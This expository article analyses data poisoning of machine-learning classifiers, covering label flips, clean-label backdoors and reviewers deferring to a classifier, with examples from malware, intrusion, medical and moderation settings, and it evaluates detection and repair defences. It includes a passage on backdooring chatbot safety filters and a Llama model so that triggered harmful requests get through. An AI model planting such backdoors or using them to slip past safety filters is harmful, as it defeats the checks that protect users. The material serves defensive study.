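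Correct predictions can also corrupt the labels. If a doctor acts on a high score and prevents the illness, the patient enters the records as flagged but healthy. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score. A model refitted to current patients would estimate the risk that remains after doctors have seen the old score and possibly acted on it. In the screening example, the retrained classifier would stop flagging group A if treatment prevented more than four ninths of that group's cases.

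### When reviewers follow the classifier

Retraining corrects the errors on Group C only if reviewers label its cases correctly. The group has 240 negatives, and if reviewers wrongly confirm more than 40 of them, or one in six, the retrained classifier keeps flagging the group. Occasional mistakes in both directions wouldn't cause this, because reviewers would also dismiss some true positives, but a tendency to agree with the flag could.

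Experiments suggest that many people follow a classifier's wrong predictions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so these figures don't show how often radiologists err in practice. But the design resembles targeted poisoning, where users come to trust a classifier because it is right on ordinary cases, and it then fails on cases the attacker has chosen.

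Other studies found weaker effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with X-ray images, diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot, found that participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement. Specialists working on familiar images may be better able to check the AI's answer against their own knowledge. The pilot's acceptance rate is still three times the rate at which group C would stay flagged, though judging short written cases is a different task from checking alerts.

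Distrust can also do damage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong advice, but others dismissed alerts, and some clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the system make mistakes. If reviewers tired of false alarms dismiss more than a sixth of the real cases in group B, fewer than half of the group's labels are positive. The next classifier, trained on those labels, stops flagging group B, and nobody checks the group from then on.

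## Failures in security, medical and moderation systems

Outside spam filtering, most of the evidence of damage comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own copy of a classifier, but outsiders have also poisoned systems in use. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes one such case in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, involving VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Another case in the catalogue involves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

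### Malware files that anyone can upload

VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus programs and lists their verdicts. Anyone can upload a file, and subscribers can download both the files and the verdicts. Developers of malware detectors often use those verdicts as labels, so they train on files that strangers chose to upload.

In the case MITRE describes, someone took a sample of a common ransomware family, used a simple tool to make many altered copies and uploaded them. Several security companies then began classifying the copies as that ransomware, even though most of these files wouldn't run. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits researchers at the security company McAfee, who noticed that all the copies had the same compile time.

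This happened in real use, and it shows that outsiders can get bad examples into the data that security companies learn from. But it's weak evidence of harm to users. Blocking a broken copy of ransomware does little damage, and MITRE gives no accuracy figures, so the effect on other files is unknown. The catalogue also covers successful attacks on Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, but in those cases researchers fooled models that were already trained, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

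### Ransomware with a harmless label

Antivirus programs often recognise malware by short, fixed sequences of bytes, while a trained detector judges a file by many features. A small change to a file can therefore reverse its antivirus label while barely changing the features the detector uses. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this difference to poison eight detectors in an experiment. They altered copies of malware so that antivirus programs labelled them harmless, and copies of harmless programs so that they were labelled malware. Detectors trained on these copies with those labels tended to misclassify the original files.

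The training set had about 169,000 files, labeled by 13 antivirus programs. The attack targeted 30 malware files and 30 harmless programs, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set, all targets together | Target malware missed | Target harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 54% | 58% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 84% | 80% |
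| 100 | 3.7% | 97% | 88% |

The average F1 on clean test files fell only slightly, from 97.43% to 97.37%. The 60 targets made up about 0.1% of the 48,000 test files, so they could have little effect on the average.

A test set also counts a popular program as one file, even if millions of people run it. In a separate test, one target was the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poisoned files in the training set, all eight detectors flagged that process as malware, and when the attack targeted the WannaCry ransomware instead, all eight classified it as harmless. If a company released such a detector, it could block the same harmless program on every computer where both were installed. Precision in use would then be far lower than precision on the test set.

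Yang and colleagues also tested their altered files on the real VirusTotal. The number of antivirus programs that flagged the harmless files rose from 0 to about 26 on average. Dataset builders commonly label a file as malware when about ten programs flag it, so these files would have been mislabeled, and a classifier trained on them could learn to block good software. The altered malware would still have been labeled correctly, because the number of programs that flagged it fell only from 52 to 29.

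Nobody retrained a commercial detector on these files, and the attack works only if a developer happens to collect them. Antivirus programs would still recognise the original WannaCry, because the attack doesn't change what they look for. People would be most exposed if they relied on the trained detector alone.

### Backdoored malware detectors

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels. In the attack Severi and colleagues introduced in 2021, the attacker uses explainability tools to find features that strongly affect a detector's decisions, and builds a trigger from them. The attacker then puts the trigger into harmless files, which enter the training data with their correct labels. The detector later classifies malware with the same trigger as harmless. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) explains that regular retraining makes this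 possible, because detectors need new samples as malware changes and some come from crowdsourced feeds.

The success of such attacks varies a lot between detectors. *RAMP* (2026) gives results, averaged over five runs, for MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and MalConvGCG, a related network.

| Detector and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
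|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73% |
| MalConv, 10% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 73% |
| MalConvGCG, 1% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 14% |
| MalConvGCG, 10% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 46% |

The MalConv results also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. An attacker gets only the one run that the victim trains, so they couldn't count on 73%. But a criminal who sends malware to thousands of companies doesn't need certainty, because even at 14%, one file in seven would get past the detector, and the operator would see no change in accuracy.

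### Flipped labels in eight malware detectors

In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) used a collection of 216,352 Windows files, 65% of which were malware. They flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels in each class and published the resulting accuracies.

| Detector | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
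| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

Precision and recall fell too. For nearest neighbours, precision fell from 96.4% to 83.1% and then to 76.2%, while recall fell from 96.3% to 81.2% and then rose to 82.2%.

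These figures look alarming, but they don't mean what they seem to. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test files counted as positive:

share positive = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

For nearest neighbours, this gives 35% with no labels flipped, 38% with 10% flipped and 41% with 20% flipped. The paper defines malware as the positive class, but malware made up 65% of the files, so the published precision and recall must be for harmless files.

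The share should also have stayed at 35%, because the paper describes the test data as untouched. Instead it rose by just the amount one would expect if someone had flipped 10% and 20% of the test labels as well. On such labels, a detector that classified every file correctly would score only about 90% and 80%. The nearest-neighbour detector was close to both figures, so poisoning probably did it much less harm than the table suggests. (Its 82.2% is even slightly above 80%, which purely random flips wouldn't allow, so the flips may have followed some pattern in the files.)

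Several of the detectors also performed poorly before any poisoning. The decision tree trained on clean data did worse than a program that called every file malware, which would have scored 65%. The random forest trained on clean data recognised only 54% of harmless files as harmless, so its users would have lost access to nearly half of their legitimate software. The multi-layer perceptron improved by 11 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. I wouldn't use this study to estimate how much damage a given flip rate does.

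### An intrusion detector that fell from 97% to 29%

Intrusion detectors monitor network traffic for attacks. Anyone who can send traffic over the network can add records to the training data, but changing labels usually takes access to the stored data or control of a device that helps train the model.

In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani trained a neural network to classify network traffic as harmless or as one of many kinds of attack. They changed between 10% and 70% of the labels to another class and reported that accuracy fell from 97% to 29% on two public data sets. In one of these data sets, 80% of the traffic was harmless.

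| Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Clean accuracy × share of labels left true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 29.3% |

A detector that learned nothing false would produce the same numbers if the test labels contained the same flips as the training labels. The network could well have learned nothing false, because the true class still had the most labels. With 15 classes and 70% of labels flipped evenly, the true class kept 30% of the labels and each wrong class got 5%. Under Priebe and colleagues' result, the limit on flipped labels for 15 classes is about 93%.

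The reported recall supports the same conclusion. Averaged over the classes, it fell from 87.8% to 38.4% when 10% of the labels were wrong. The data set contains 11 records of an attack called Heartbleed, and flipping a tenth of all labels would attach that name to about 20,000 other records. A perfect detector would then appear to miss nearly every record labelled Heartbleed. The same calculation for all 15 classes gives a perfect detector an average recall of about 33%, close to the published 38.4%.

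A network that memorised every false label could also lose accuracy in this way, but a small network is unlikely to memorise most of 2.8 million records. The drop to 29% therefore probably comes from false labels in the test data. The poisoned network may still have missed some rare attacks, but we can't tell how many from these results.

### When more than half the labels are wrong

With two classes, wrong labels outnumber true ones once the flip rate passes 50%, and the model learns the rule in reverse. If an attacker flips 70% of the labels in both classes of the screening example, the learned probability is 0.7 − 0.4η, which falls as the true probability η rises.

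| Group | True share positive | Learned probability | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 34% | no |
| B | 60% | 46% | no |
| C | 40% | 54% | yes |
| D | 0.7% | 69.7% | yes |

The classifier flags 9,000 cases, of which 220 are truly positive. Its precision is 2.4%, its recall is 22% and its accuracy is 4.4%. That accuracy equals the clean classifier's error rate, and reversing every answer would restore the clean classifier's answers.

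An attacker would rarely want this, because an intrusion detector that raised an alarm on nearly all ordinary traffic wouldn't stay in use for long. But passing 50% within one small group, as with group B earlier, hides that group and leaves the rest of the classifier working.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Internet of Things Systems*, Kone, Toutsop and colleagues collected traffic from more than 100 smart devices, such as cameras and light bulbs, while launching attacks on them. They then trained a decision tree to separate normal traffic from abnormal. Its accuracy was 98% with clean labels and fell to 86%, 74%, 64%, 54% and 50% as they flipped 10% to 50% of the labels. With exactly 50% flipped, the labels carry no information. They describe a decision tree as branching until it is certain of each example's class. A tree grown that far gives single false labels their own leaves,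 where there are no correct labels to outvote them.

### How a larger vote protects an intrusion detector

A classifier's settings can matter as much as its type. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues compared six algorithms on four two-class security data sets, flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random. Their clearest results are for nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by a vote among the most similar training cases.

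| Data set | 3 neighbours, clean | 3 neighbours, 25% flipped | 15 neighbours, clean | 15 neighbours, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.5% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| CTU-13 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 96.6% | 87.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6% | 64.5% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6% | 73.5% | 99.4% | 90.4% |

Two false labels can decide a vote among three neighbours, but deciding a vote among 15 takes eight. If all the neighbours truly belong to one class and 25% of labels are wrong at random, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time with three neighbours and 2% with 15. The measured losses are larger than these figures, so the share of wrong labels may have been higher than the stated rate.

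Flipping 15% of the labels in UNSW-NB15 lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 15 percentage points and raised its false positive rate by about the same amount. It lowered the random forest's accuracy by 8.5 points.

Poisoning sometimes raised a detector's recall while making it useless in practice. Paracha and colleagues report that when the share of flipped labels in CIC-IDS-2017 rose from 20% to 25%, the accuracy of an SVM and a naive Bayes classifier fell by 35 percentage points. Recall rose by 33 points, but the false positive rate rose by 74. About 36% of the traffic was malicious, so precision can't have been above 43%. With more than half of the alerts false, the security team would have spent most of its time on harmless traffic. The paper's tables give identical attack success rates for the two models on all four data sets, possibly because of a copying error, so these results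 may belong to only one of them.

### Shared training for intrusion detection

Companies can also train an intrusion detector together through federated learning, which lets any participant poison it. Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, simulated 20 participants, including three malicious ones that altered a tenth of their training records from one class. With ordinary averaging of the participants' models, recall for that class fell from 76.1% to 3.6%, and F1 for the whole model from 89.8% to 76.0%.

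This data set labels traffic by type, such as Tor or VPN connections, which hide its origin. The failure would matter to a company that wants to detect these tools on its network, but it isn't a missed attack. On a second data set, whose classes were real attacks such as botnets and floods of requests, the same method lowered F1 from 94.2% to 91.8%.

The 72-point fall in recall is far larger than the 6 points that Tolpegin and colleagues measured with 10% malicious participants. One possible reason is that the data were divided very unevenly, so a few participants may have held most of the examples of the attacked class. When the malicious participants altered half of their records from that class instead of a tenth, F1 fell by less than two more points. Because the smallest amount of poison tested already did most of the damage, the experiment doesn't show how little an attacker would need.

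### Missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests

Strangers usually can't add scans to a hospital's training data the way they can add files to VirusTotal, but the staff and contractors who label the scans can change the data. If several hospitals train a shared model, anyone who controls one hospital's data can also poison the model, as in the intrusion experiment.

In experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues attacked pneumonia detection and raised the miss rate in a chosen group of patients. Paracha and colleagues also cite attacks on classifiers for breast and skin cancer. To see what such an attack could mean for patients, suppose the screening example is a test for a disease, and someone relabels 41 chosen patients out of 10,000, either sick patients in group B or healthy ones in group C.

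| Result for 10,000 new patients | Honest labels | 41 sick patients labelled healthy | 41 healthy patients labelled sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 220 | 460 | 60 |
| Healthy patients sent for more tests | 220 | 60 | 460 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 78% | 54% | 94% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 97.6% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| Share of cleared patients who are sick | 2.4% | 4.9% | 0.7% |

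After the first attack, the test seems better to doctors who see only the flagged patients, but 240 more sick patients go home without treatment. Some will come back when their symptoms get worse, perhaps months later and to a different doctor, so the hospital may never connect them with the test.

The second attack makes the test catch more disease, but 240 more healthy patients get follow-up tests. Doctors would notice this sooner, because the number of negative follow-ups would more than double. Whether patients end up worse off depends on the disease, since an extra blood test does little harm but an unnecessary biopsy can cause complications.

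### Hate speech in the attacker's chosen style

Content moderation classifiers learn from what people post, so anyone with an account may be able to add to the training data. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in text classifiers without changing any labels. The trigger was a writing style instead of a particular word, which makes it hard to find by searching for unusual terms.

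On a hate speech data set, the attack success rate rose from 0 to about 60% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed near 90%. A film review classifier was much easier to attack, with a success rate close to 100% when only 1% or 2% of the training data was poisoned.

The effect of the 60% on users would depend on which label the attacker wants. If it is "harmless", about six in ten hateful posts in the chosen style get through to the people they target. If it is "hateful", the classifier blocks about six in ten harmless posts in that style. Either way, overall recall or precision could change very little because few ordinary users write in the chosen style, even though the attacker can use it in every post.

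A poisoning rate of 10% would be hard to reach on a large platform, where it could mean writing millions of posts. The attack is more realistic against a small forum or a classifier trained on a few thousand examples.

Attackers can also poison a classifier through user reports if the platform treats those reports as labels. The closest evidence from deployed systems is the "not spam" voting by spammers described earlier. On a social network, a coordinated group could do the reverse and report harmless posts as abuse. Under the share-of-labels rule, the group would have to get more than half of a set of similar posts labelled as harmful. That takes 101 false labels for a community with 200 similar posts and 10,001 for one with 20,000, so small communities would be the easiest to silence.

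Users can quickly corrupt a system that learns from them directly, as happened with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and trained on its conversations there. According to MITRE, users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language, partly through its "repeat after me" function. Tay then began to produce such language unprompted in conversations with other people. Tay generated text instead of classifying it, so precision and recall don't apply, but a moderation filter that retrained on unchecked user feedback would be vulnerable to the same kind of campaign.

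The filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs are classifiers too, and a backdoor in one could let harmful requests through whenever they contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in a chatbot model, Llama, rather than in a filter. If a developer trained a chatbot and its filter on the same poisoned conversations, both could learn the same backdoor, and the filter would then miss the harmful requests that the chatbot had learned to answer.

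## Detecting the damage and restoring the classifier

Testing a classifier for poisoning can be unreliable because the test cases often come from the same source as the training data. If an attacker relabelled 30% of the positives before the developer set some data aside for testing, about 30% of the test positives have false labels too.

### When the test labels are false too

This table shows how two rules in the screening example score on test labels with the same flips as the training labels. The true values are in brackets.

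| Labels flipped | Groups flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of positives | A (poisoned rule) | 94.6% (94.8%) | 63% (90%) | 54% (54%) |
| 30% of positives | A, B (clean rule) | 93.9% (95.6%) | 55% (78%) | 78% (78%) |
| 30% of negatives | A, B, C (poisoned rule) | 70.6% (94.8%) | 77% (67%) | 29% (94%) |
| 30% of negatives | A, B (clean rule) | 69.9% (95.6%) | 85% (78%) | 23% (78%) |

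After either attack, a developer who picks the rule with the higher measured accuracy will keep the poisoned one.

When the attacker hides positives, measured recall is still right, but measured precision is much too low. For example, 162 of the 540 true positives in group A now count as false alarms.

When the attacker relabels negatives, the biggest error is in recall. About 2,560 harmless cases in group D are labeled positive, so each counts as a miss. An operator who lowered the threshold to catch these supposed misses would flag all 10,000 cases.

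Measured balanced error is also wrong, but it still ranks the rules correctly. The formula that Menon and colleagues proved can also be turned around to give the true value:

true balanced error = (measured balanced error − (α + β) / 2) / (1 − α − β)

As before, α is the share of positive labels that are false and β the share of negative labels that are false. After the first attack, α is 0 and β is 300 / 9,300, or 3.2%. Correcting for these false labels changes the clean rule's balanced error from the measured 13.4% to the true 12.2%, and the poisoned rule's from 24.2% to 23.3%. The correction requires only the sum of α and β, but the developer usually doesn't know that sum.

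### What a small clean test set can show

The alternative is to check some test cases by a method the attacker can't influence, such as a biopsy or an expert's examination of a file. If n checked positives give a recall of r, the standard error is

√(r × (1 − r) / n)

With 100 positives, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points at a recall of 78% and 5.0 points at 54%. Hiding 30% of the positives lowers recall by 24 points, about five times the standard error, so the test would almost certainly reveal it. A fall of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. At a recall of 78%, reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,700 positives. If 10% of cases are positive, someone would have to check about 17,000 random cases to find that many, compared with 1,000 to find 100.

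Precision is easier to measure than recall because staff who review flagged cases label them as part of their work. But an attack that hides positives raises precision while lowering recall, so the classifier appears to be improving if only precision is measured.

Checking the training labels can be more efficient than testing the model if the checker samples the right group. Suppose an attacker has stopped the classifier from flagging group B by relabelling 41 of the group's positive cases as negative. A random sample of 100 training cases has a one in three chance of containing any of these labels. A sample of 100 cases from group B would contain about ten, all wrong in the same direction. The operator can find the group because its estimated probability, 49.75%, is just below the threshold. Correcting those ten labels gives group B 209 positive labels out of 400, and the retrained classifier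 flags it again.

An attacker can make the false labels harder to find by flipping more of them, which moves the group further from the threshold. But false labels then make up a larger share of the group, so someone who checks the group finds them sooner.

### Which check detects which attack

| Check | Many flips in one class | Failure of one rare class or group | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels | yes | rarely | rarely |
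| Overall accuracy on clean cases | sometimes | rarely | no |
| Precision and recall by class | yes | yes, with enough checked cases from that class or group | no |
| Changes in individual predictions | yes | yes, if broken down by class and group | no |
| Trigger tests | no | no | yes, if the tester finds the trigger |

The first check is the share of positive labels, which can be measured without clean labels. In the screening example, 300 flips lower that share from 10% to 7%, a drop about ten times the ordinary variation between samples of 10,000. The 41 chosen flips lower it only to 9.6%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

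Dahme gives a similar list, in which the F1 score for each class detects label flips but not backdoors, and overall accuracy detects neither. When one class fails, the size of that class limits how far overall accuracy can fall.

Comparing the old and new models' predictions on the same cases is another check that needs no labels. In the screening example, hiding 30% of the positives changes 400 predictions, all from flagged to not flagged, although accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. A one-sided shift like this is worth investigating, though new, unpoisoned training data could also cause it.

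The number of changed predictions means little without a baseline. In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) had a model classify tweets about a respiratory virus as positive, negative or neutral. They put five labelled tweets into each prompt instead of retraining the model, then altered some of those examples by swapping in synonyms or inserting "not". Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 36.9%, although 67.4% of the predictions changed.

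According to the paper, a placeholder function simulated the predictions, so the altered examples may have had no effect at all, even though the result looks like damage that accuracy misses. Random guessing among three labels gives an accuracy of about 33%, and two independent random guesses differ 66.7% of the time. To avoid mistaking ordinary variation between training runs for damage, an operator can train twice on clean data, with different random seeds, and count how many predictions change.

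In a trigger test, a tester adds a suspected mark to clean cases and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. This would expose the white square in Khan and Abusager's experiment immediately, but a tester can't try every possible mark.

### Moving the threshold back

If the flips are random within each class and the operator knows both rates, a new threshold can undo the damage without retraining. Substituting a true probability of 0.5 into the formula for the learned probability gives

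new threshold = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2

With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0, the new threshold is 0.35, which lies between the poisoned estimates for group B (42%) and group C (28%). The classifier therefore flags A and B again, and precision and recall both return to 78%.

Operators rarely know the flip rates, but Menon and colleagues showed how to estimate them from the model's own output. If some cases are certainly positive, only flipped labels can keep their learned probability below 1. The same reasoning applies to certain negatives, so

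ρ₊ = 1 − (highest learned probability)

ρ₋ = lowest learned probability

Extreme values are sensitive to outliers, so the researchers suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, computed on cases the model hasn't trained on. They flipped the labels on 20% of positives and 40% of negatives, then set the threshold from the estimated flip rates. The error rate on the email data was 10.8%, compared with 10.3% using the exact flip rates and 6.5% with clean labels. On the digits, it was 4.1% with either the estimated or exact rates and 3.6% with clean labels.

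The screening example has no group of certain positives, so the estimate of ρ₊ is too high. The highest learned probability is 63%, which gives ρ₊ = 0.37 instead of 0.3. The resulting threshold, 0.32, still restores the clean rule because no group's learned probability lies between 0.32 and the correct threshold, 0.35.

That result was lucky because it depended on group A. If group A didn't exist and no labels had been flipped, the highest learned probability would be 60%, and the method would wrongly estimate that 40% of positives had been flipped. The "repaired" threshold of 0.30 would then make the classifier flag group C, lowering precision from 60% to 50% but raising recall from 52% to 87%. With a linear model, the method may instead detect no flips when there are many, because the model's estimates can approach 0 and 1 whatever the flip rates are.

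The repair also fails when an attacker chooses which cases to relabel. If the attacker relabels 60 positives in group B, the classifier learns a probability of 0.45 for that group. The flip rate for the whole class is 6%, so the repair sets the threshold at 0.47, and the classifier still doesn't flag group B. After 81 such flips, group B's learned probability falls below group C's, and no threshold can flag B without also flagging C.

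### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested both a filter on the training data and a change of thresholds against their own attacks on SpamBayes.

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much harm each message does. The researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained SpamBayes with and without the suspect message, and compared the mistakes. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. In such a small training set, one harmful message has a visible effect.

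Every dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack emails and rejected no ordinary spam. Rejecting ordinary spam would deprive the filter of training examples and could lower recall. With only 120 ordinary spam messages tested, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 2.5%.

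The defence couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future email, and the validation messages may contain few of the words it poisons.

The second defence resets the two thresholds. The researchers trained SpamBayes on half of the messages, scored the other half and chose new thresholds that better separated spam from legitimate mail. They expected this to work because an attack that raises all scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

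With the defence in place, the dictionary attacks sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder and caused only a moderate amount to be marked "unsure". But almost all spam was also marked "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. If only mail in the spam folder counts as detected, the defence preserved precision but lost nearly all recall. The attack had probably raised the scores of legitimate mail more than those of spam, which were already high, so the scores overlapped and no pair of thresholds could separate the two kinds of mail.

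### Filters that remove unusual examples

Many defences remove training examples that look abnormal, for example because they are far from the rest of their class or the model fits them poorly. This works against careless attackers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, and none of the older attacks they tried got past them.

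The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filters. Although each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam collection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Filters can miss poisoned examples that resemble one another, because these examples don't look isolated and a model that has learned the false rule fits them well. The researchers knew the clean training data, the test cases and the training method, which a real attacker might not, and they tested only linear classifiers. Even so, an operator can't assume that data are clean just because they have been filtered.

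A filter can also do damage when there is no poison, because it can remove hard cases as if they were errors. Suppose the labels in the screening example are unpoisoned and the operator removes the 5% of each class that the model fits worst. This removes 450 negatives: all 60 in group A, all 160 in B and 230 of the 240 in C. The share of positive labels in group C rises from 40% to 94%, so the retrained classifier flags it. Recall rises to 94% and precision falls to 67%, the same as if an attacker had relabelled 30% of the negatives.

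If the attacker has hidden group B by flipping 41 chosen labels, the same filter removes all 41 false labels, but it also removes 411 correct negative labels. The classifier then flags groups A, B and C again.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for collections of captioned images removed 5% of a collection that contained no poison. The filter removed 43% of the examples in that collection that ranked as highly unusual on at least three of six measures, although this pattern didn't appear in all the clean data tested.

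The examples lost in this way often come from rare groups. *Like Oil and Water* tested a filter called EPIc on photographs of birds and faces. The filter removed nearly all the poison in most tests, but also most of the rarest genuine group, such as blond men in a task about hair colour. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 3 to 14 points lower with the ordinary filter than with a version that could not remove under-represented examples. On the faces, that group's accuracy was 40.5% with the ordinary filter and 54.8% with the modified one, while overall accuracy was 94% with both.

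Methods that help rare groups can have the opposite fault of amplifying the poison. One of them trains a model, finds the examples the model misclassifies and gives those more weight in a second round of training. It can't distinguish rare examples from poisoned ones, so it gives both more weight. On the face photographs, a backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time when the method could amplify the poison, and 0.3% of the time when the researchers prevented it from doing so.

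The conflict may be hard to avoid. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter meant to protect privacy by removing examples that a model memorises. The filter also removed more examples from minority groups and lowered accuracy for those groups. The paper describes this bias as almost part of the definition of memorisation, since a model memorises an example more when few others resemble it.

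Unequal class sizes can make poison detectors fail altogether. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors against a backdoor in a set of handwritten digits that had one large class and nine small ones.

| Size of the large class relative to the others | Poison found by AC | Poison found by SCALE-UP | Clean images flagged by SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 61.8% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 100 to 1 | 31.5% | 100% | 84.3% |
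| 200 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At 100 to 1, SCALE-UP found all the poison but would have discarded most of the clean data with it. At 200 to 1, it found almost none of the poison, and the third detector, ASSET, found none.

Lin and colleagues propose judging each image separately instead of comparing it with its class. They add random noise to the image several times and compute

score = average over the noise of the largest change in any class's probability

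A trigger tends to keep the prediction fixed despite the noise, so a low score is suspicious. Setting the cut-off using clean images lets the operator choose in advance roughly what share of clean images to lose. The method requires clean images that resemble the rest of the data and a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor.

Many other defences start from a set of verified examples, commonly assumed to number between 100 and 10,000 according to *SAGE*. One of them, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training data by default, and its accuracy and F1 fall from about 0.9 to 0.7 as this share shrinks towards 0.5%. A small verified set is also likely to contain few members of rare groups, so the defence may mistake those groups for poison. *SAGE* suggests verifying some poisoned examples as well as clean ones, since investigators of an attack usually find both.

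### Voting among separately trained models

Voting offers a guarantee that filters lack. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. The prediction can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is no more than

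(votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, and sometimes one lower because of how the method breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes one version and adds another.

Using more models allows larger vote margins but leaves each model with less data. This table shows how many images could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing correct answers for half of the test set.

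| Images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score above 90%, the operator loses more than 20 points of accuracy in exchange for protection against nine images out of 50,000. The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can only flip labels, because each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels.

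Splitting the data harms rare classes most. Dahme's training set contained about 182 trucks. If an operator divided it into 1,000 parts, about 83% of the parts would contain no trucks, and the models trained on them could never vote for that class. Recall for trucks would probably be close to zero even without an attack.

The guarantee also assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose an operator splits the screening example into five equal parts, each with 80 cases from group B, 48 of them positive. All five models flag the group, so the formula guarantees the result against two flips. The attacker actually has to flip nine labels in each of three parts, or 27 in total. Splitting the data still makes this classifier easier to attack, because the attacker has to change only three of the five votes. Changing the result of a single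 model trained on all the data would take 41 flips.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found the same thing in real data. They calculated how many flips each model could withstand instead of assuming one. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 models then tolerated 219 flips for half of the correctly classified images, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than the vote. Their main calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

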